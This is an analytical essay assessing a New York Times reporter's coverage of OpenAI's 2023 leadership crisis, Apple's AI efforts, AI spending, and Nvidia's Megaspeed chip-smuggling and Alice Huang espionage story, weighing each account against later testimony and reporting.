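The directors chose Murati to replace Altman, but within days she was publicly demanding his return. In March 2024 Isaac, Mickle and Metz reported that she had helped bring about his removal. She had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and then taken her concerns to the board, according to people familiar with the matter. She had described him as a manager who won colleagues over to his decisions and undermined those who challenged him.

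In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), Murati said that former board members were making her a scapegoat to save face. She said that the directors had asked for her feedback, that she had told them only what she had already told Altman, and that she had fought the firing "aggressively".

Two years later, the trial confirmed most of The Times's account. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), Murati did write the private memo, dated September 30, 2022, and complained in it that "constant panic around our projects" was causing chaos and that Altman went around her instead of asking her directly. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their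 decision, and that afterward she seemed uninterested in telling her staff so. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind."

If anything, the Times report understated Murati's part, since it did not include the screenshots she had given to Sutskever. But she was right about what she did after the firing. Her signature was the first on the employees' letter, and that Sunday night she texted Altman that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". She may also have been right that former directors were behind the story. They had a motive to share the blame, and readers in 2024 had no way to judge how much that motive mattered.

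Her evidence is consistent with both explanations of the firing. She called her own concerns "completely management related", but in texts that same night she told Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi".

### New devices, Apple's late start and the spending boom

Mickle's coverage of Apple and A.I. overlapped in September 2023, when he and Metz reported that Altman and Jony Ive were working with Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank on a device that could replace the smartphone. A year later Ive confirmed the project to Mickle for a profile. In May 2025 OpenAI bought Ive's device start-up, io, in a deal worth about $6.5 billion. The project was of interest to readers of *After Steve* because Ive, who had lost influence at Apple, was now trying to make the iPhone obsolete.

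Mickle also covered an earlier attempt to build an A.I. device. In November 2023 he, Erin Griffith and the photographer Kelsey McClellan profiled Humane, a start-up founded by two former Apple employees, which had made a wearable A.I. assistant called the Ai Pin. In June 2024 he and Griffith reported that sales were slow and that Humane was talking to HP about selling the company. HP bought most of Humane's assets in February 2025.

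His reporting on Apple's own A.I. described a company that had started late and needed help. In March 2024 he and two colleagues reported that Apple was talking to Google about a partnership in generative A.I. In May he wrote, with Brian X. Chen and Metz, that Apple had gone through its biggest reorganization in a decade to bring the technology to the iPhone. Apple made its first deal with OpenAI instead, and announced it that June along with a better version of Siri. In January 2025 Mickle wrote about Apple's A.I. summaries, which had garbled news stories and angered publishers. Apple postponed the better Siri that March. In January 2026, nearly two years after Mickle reported the talks with Google, Apple announced a partnership in which Google's models would power the new Siri.

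In September 2024 he profiled Jim Covello, the head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, who thought technology companies were spending far too much on A.I. Covello warned that building too much of what the world doesn't need "typically ends badly". Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, published in October.

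Covello doubted that A.I. could solve problems complex enough to justify its cost, and that the companies would earn back what they spent. He was wrong about what A.I. could solve, since A.I. systems have now solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Nobody can know yet whether the companies will earn back their spending. In December 2024, Mickle and Metz raised a related doubt about whether rapid progress could continue as A.I. companies ran out of training data, but it has continued.

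### Ethics, a lawsuit and Mickle's own views

In a statement on his Times author page, from about January 2025, Mickle wrote that he does not own or trade individual stocks and saves for retirement through index and target funds. Apple and Nvidia are among the largest holdings in most American index funds, so he has some stake in both, as millions of other savers do. He accepts no "gifts, money or favors", a rule he traces to a sports journalism professor who handed out brown lunch bags and told students not to eat the free food in the press box. He also promised to honor his commitments to protect sources, "particularly on sensitive stories", which is why readers did not learn who had talked about Murati.

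In December 2023 his employer, The Times, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, alleging that they had trained A.I. systems on its articles without permission. Both companies deny the claims. Because of the possible conflict of interest, The Times discloses the suit in its articles about OpenAI. It sued after the November and December articles on the crisis and before the one on Murati, but it had been negotiating with both companies since the spring of 2023. Disclosure lets readers allow for a possible bias, but it doesn't show whether the coverage is biased. The sworn testimony is more reassuring because it supports much of what the reporters wrote, and Sutskever, one of the main witnesses, still had a financial interest in OpenAI and so no obvious reason to help the paper.

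Mickle does not appear to have publicly stated his own view of A.I. risk. In his Times biography and the 2024 interview, he treats generative A.I. as a business story. In January 2026 he was the guest on *The Chip Whisperer* (2026), an episode of the podcast Face-Off about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its published description does not mention A.I. safety. The fears in the OpenAI articles are those of the people he and his colleagues wrote about, above all Sutskever, who worried that the technology could wipe out humanity. The December article, signed by four reporters, does ask in their own voice whether a company so prone to infighting "can be trusted" with A.I., but that question is about OpenAI's management.

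## Nvidia and chips for China: the reporting, the denials and Jensen Huang's resignation

By 2024, Mickle was also covering Nvidia, the dominant supplier of A.I. chips. By October 2025, its annual revenue had grown nearly sevenfold in four years, and it was the world's most valuable public company. US officials fear that China could use its chips to develop weapons, watch dissidents and overtake the United States in A.I., so the Biden and Trump administrations tightened export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries.

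Under these rules, a seller needs a license to send restricted chips to China or to supply a company on a blacklist called the entity list. But a data center in Malaysia can often buy the chips legally and rent their computing power to customers in China. Such rentals can still be illegal if the data center is acting for a Chinese company, according to *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), which Mickle co-wrote for The New York Times. Much of the argument over Nvidia is about whether particular chips stayed in Southeast Asia or went on to China.

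### Huang's case for selling to China

In July 2025 Mickle described how Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, had persuaded the Trump administration to lift one of these restrictions. In April the administration had effectively blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules on sales to China. Huang met Trump at the White House in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would license H20 sales.

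Huang argued that if American companies left China, Chinese chip makers would take over the market and become stronger competitors everywhere else. He still held that view in December 2026, when he told senators that older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad wherever Washington permits it (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

The administration reversed itself, but it is less clear that Huang was the reason. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that the decision was part of a bargain with China over rare-earth magnets. Mickle's 2019 story about Tim Cook and the tariffs had the same weakness. In both cases, it is easier to show that the executive had access to the president than that the access changed policy.

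### The Megaspeed investigation

In early August 2025, Mickle and his colleagues began to hear talk in technology circles about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company they had not heard of before. They already knew that US officials suspected some data centers in Southeast Asia of smuggling chips to China. On LinkedIn, they found a photograph of Jensen Huang at an industry party, sitting beside Alice Huang (no relation), who said she was Megaspeed's chief executive.

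Mickle told this story to a Times colleague in an interview excerpted in *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026). Ana Swanson, who covers trade for The Times, said in the same interview that trade records had convinced her. The records listed huge shipments of Nvidia's most advanced technology from California to Malaysia.

The Times published the results on October 9, 2025. The writers included Swanson, Mickle and Paul Mozur, a technology correspondent in Taipei, and the paper credited eight others with reporting or research. They visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people.

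Megaspeed was the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company whose owners include China's central government, until it split off in 2023. Its later purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. In 2024 it set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. One shipment in June 2024 contained $25.4 million worth of servers.

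Most of the chips came from Aivres, a California company. WireScreen, a corporate-records service, identifies Aivres as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that has been on the entity list since 2023 for supporting China's military. Nvidia needs a license to sell to Inspur, but legal experts told the reporters that Nvidia could sell freely to Aivres because it is based in the United States.

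The reporters traced Speedmatrix's registered address to a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign on it. Three people told them that a US official had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data center in September 2024 and that Nvidia equipment there was still in boxes. Boxed equipment worries inspectors because a smuggler can show it to them and then ship it elsewhere.

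The trade records are good evidence of what Megaspeed bought and where the goods first arrived, but they can't show where the chips went next. The Times wrote that US officials suspected that chips were diverted to China but had no conclusive evidence.

The evidence that the two Huangs were close was much weaker. It consisted of photographs and video from two evenings in Taipei and the recollection of Parker Schmitt, a software executive. Schmitt said Alice Huang had bet a group at a bar that she could get Jensen Huang to join them, and he "immediately showed up". A person close to Nvidia said Jensen Huang had planned to attend anyway.

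### Nvidia's first denials

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said there was no evidence that anyone had smuggled the company's chips into China. He said Megaspeed ran "a small commercial cloud" and belonged to a company based outside China with no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia employees had visited Megaspeed's facilities that week, he said, and "found no evidence of diversion". Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable laws.

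A Times article published 13 months later, reprinted by Business Standard as *The secret Jensen Huang kept for more than a year* (2026), described what was happening inside Nvidia at the time. It reported that when the paper first called, in September 2025, Jensen Huang was agitated by the suggestion that he and Alice Huang might be close. His daughter Madison, who acted as his chief of staff, pressed the communications team to push back hard, and the company used a crisis communications firm. They insisted the relationship was purely about business.

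### The intelligence reports and the resignation

On October 29, 2026, The Times reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset and, while watching her, had discovered her close relationship with Jensen Huang. The Times also reported that Trump had learned of the findings about a year earlier and chosen not to act. The report relied on people briefed on the surveillance, who stayed anonymous because the findings came from classified intelligence, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026).

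Nvidia's reply was less sweeping than in 2025. It said that Jensen Huang's dealings with her were "not unusual or unexpected" for a chief executive and a customer, and that customers like Megaspeed received no sensitive trade secrets. It also said it was "confident" that the government would warn the company about anyone it considered a threat. That confidence was misplaced, because the administration never warned Huang about her.

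On November 6, the Financial Times reported on a US memo about the case. The same day, the Times reported that Alice Huang had been a spy for the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, as quoted in Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026). By the next day, US officials were describing the relationship as romantic, according to Moon's *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (2026).

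That weekend, according to The Information's *Sex, Lies and AI Chips*, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, visited Jensen Huang at home and asked if the press was right about the relationship. Huang admitted that it was. He then told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife and would cooperate with an independent investigation by the board, as Cole reported in *Who is Alice Huang?* (2026). A later Times article credited its own October report with prompting the admission. The timing suggests that the November 6 reports had at least as much to do with it, and the Financial Times deserves a share of the credit.

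After the admission, Nvidia said he would continue as chief executive "without interruption", and Trump called him "an honorable guy". On Wednesday, November 11, a Times reporter called to ask him about a second relationship, with an executive who reported to him. The board held an emergency meeting, and he resigned less than 24 hours later.

That weekend, Mickle, Swanson, Mozur, Jonathan Swan, Julian E. Barnes and Maggie Haberman published the full account that Business Standard reprinted. They based it on documents, a year of reporting and discussions with more than 100 people, many of them anonymous. They did not name the reporter who made the call.

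The order of events leaves little doubt that the call set off the resignation, but it may not have been the board's main reason. Wired's sources said the directors cared less about the affairs than about his repeated dishonesty, according to The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, since the call showed the directors that he had kept another secret from them.

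### Trump and the reinstatement

Trump suggested that Nvidia bring Jensen Huang back. The Times reported on November 22 that the board had rejected the idea, but the board reinstated him the next day, 11 days after he had resigned. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reported that the board, citing input from the US government, said his return posed no national security risk. The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Job May Be Even More Difficult Now* called the reinstatement "a stunning maneuver orchestrated by President Donald Trump".

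Jensen Huang later testified that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job. He also said Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure the board. Trump has acknowledged that he supported Huang's return partly because the stock market was falling, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang also told senators he had given $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom.

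All this makes Mickle's July 2025 account of Huang's influence more believable. It also suggests that Trump needed less persuading than "persuaded" implies, because he already regarded Nvidia as essential to the economy and the stock market.

### Whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence

Swan, Barnes and Haberman, writing without Mickle, gave the most detailed account of the allegation in The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026). They reported that Alice Huang had been in touch with an officer of the Ministry of State Security from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026. They also reported that US agencies had gathered evidence that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the same ministry. Officials were still trying to establish how far their work with Chinese intelligence went.

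China denies the allegations. Jensen Huang testified that he did not believe she was a spy or an intelligence asset and that he had never given her sensitive information, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Trump and other allies have questioned whether she was spying, although Trump's advisers had told him about the intelligence at least twice. She has not responded to The Times's requests for comment.

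The Times is probably right about what US officials concluded. Multiple people with knowledge of the intelligence described it, and the White House did not deny it when the paper asked for comment on November 22. But the public can't check whether the officials are right. Sworn testimony later confirmed much of what Mickle and his colleagues had written about OpenAI, but there is no comparable confirmation here. Several articles about the same intelligence don't independently confirm it.

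The Times called her an "asset" in October and a "spy" on November 6, but the fullest evidence it has published about her, in the November 22 article, is of contacts with an intelligence officer. Contacts over more than a year are suspicious, but they don't establish what she did for the ministry. NPR wrote more cautiously in December that, according to US officials, she had contact with a Chinese spy agency.

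It is also unclear what, if anything, China gained. According to Scribner's *The mysterious woman at the center of Nvidia's Chinese spy scandal* (2026), the Times reported that the ministry had recruited her to gather information about Jensen Huang and to influence his views on selling chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that she had obtained trade secrets. Huang had publicly criticized the export controls since 2023, before Megaspeed received its first large shipments, and Nvidia's sales are enough to explain his lobbying.

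### Whether Megaspeed smuggled chips

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he "regretfully" believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public admission of something he and Nvidia had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

By then the denial was hard to maintain. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors had charged nine people, including an Nvidia worker, over illegal exports of A.I. servers to China, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five U.S. prosecutions over alleged attempts to move Nvidia equipment to China through Southeast Asia and companies that looked legitimate.

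It is still unproven whether Megaspeed was involved in smuggling. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was investigating the company and its affiliates. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate the allegations. The Commerce Department's inquiry has passed to the Justice Department. Some of Megaspeed's chips went to data centers in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese companies such as Alibaba, an arrangement that may be legal.

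The evidence against Megaspeed is stronger than it was in October 2025, mainly because of Huang's testimony. He said Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to the company but "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". An honest customer might have had commercial reasons to refuse. The refusal fits what the US inspector had found in 2024, but it can't show that any chips crossed the border.

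### What Nvidia knew

Huang told the senators that he had learned in 2024 that the US was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, after the problems with inspections.

This makes Nvidia's statements to The Times in October 2025 look misleading. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier, yet it described the company as an ordinary cloud business operating within the rules, and its officials said Megaspeed had raised no red flags. Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but didn't explain why. Rizzo may have been accurate about what Nvidia's employees saw that week, but he left out the fact most important to readers, that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

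The ban doesn't seem to have worked. On December 1, 2026, two days before the hearing, The Times published an investigation into how Nvidia's chips kept reaching China. Its reporters reviewed shipping records showing that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received more than $800 million worth of Nvidia technology between October 2025 and February 2026. The shipments suggest that Nvidia was enforcing its ban badly or had not told its suppliers about it. They don't prove that Nvidia itself broke the ban, because it often sells chips to server makers, which sell the finished machines to others.

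The investigation found that Nvidia had repeatedly overlooked signs of smuggling, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). In one case a reseller bought $28 million of equipment for a supposed Singapore customer that had no phone number and claimed to apply blockchain to e-cigarettes. Huang had joked that nobody could smuggle a Blackwell system, a set of servers weighing nearly two tons, in a pocket or backpack, but a Taiwanese indictment quotes a defendant's text message asking for a forklift.

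About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. Teter called the government's reporting requirements "a nightmare" and argued that they should cover only sales above $1 billion. That threshold would have exempted the $28 million sale and any shipment to Speedmatrix of the size described in 2025.

Rakesh Bhandari of the University of California, Berkeley, made the most useful criticism of the investigation. He said it left unclear how much of the smuggling resulted from "willful blindness" among Nvidia's top managers. He is right that missing a warning sign is different from choosing to ignore it, and a small compliance team could explain either. The Megaspeed case is more troubling on this point than the others, because managers had noticed a problem and acted on it before the company told reporters there was none.

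Huang told the committee that Nvidia had complied with export law and had never knowingly diverted chips. He blamed a supply chain in which smuggled machines came from "our customers' customers' customer". He also said he was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates "through media reports, just as you are", though Nvidia had spent a year deflecting questions from the reporters behind them. Senators of both parties were openly skeptical. AP described Teter's testimony from the day before as contradicting Huang's. After the hearing, Nvidia said Huang had made clear that it complied with the law.

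A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That counts in their favor, because prosecutors can see records that reporters can't. But the official was unnamed, the department's investigation was still open, and the president, who oversees the department, had just helped Huang get his job back. The statement also didn't clear Megaspeed.

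Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with" but about national security and why the government had let him put it at risk (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026). The committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick, whose department enforces the export controls, if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.
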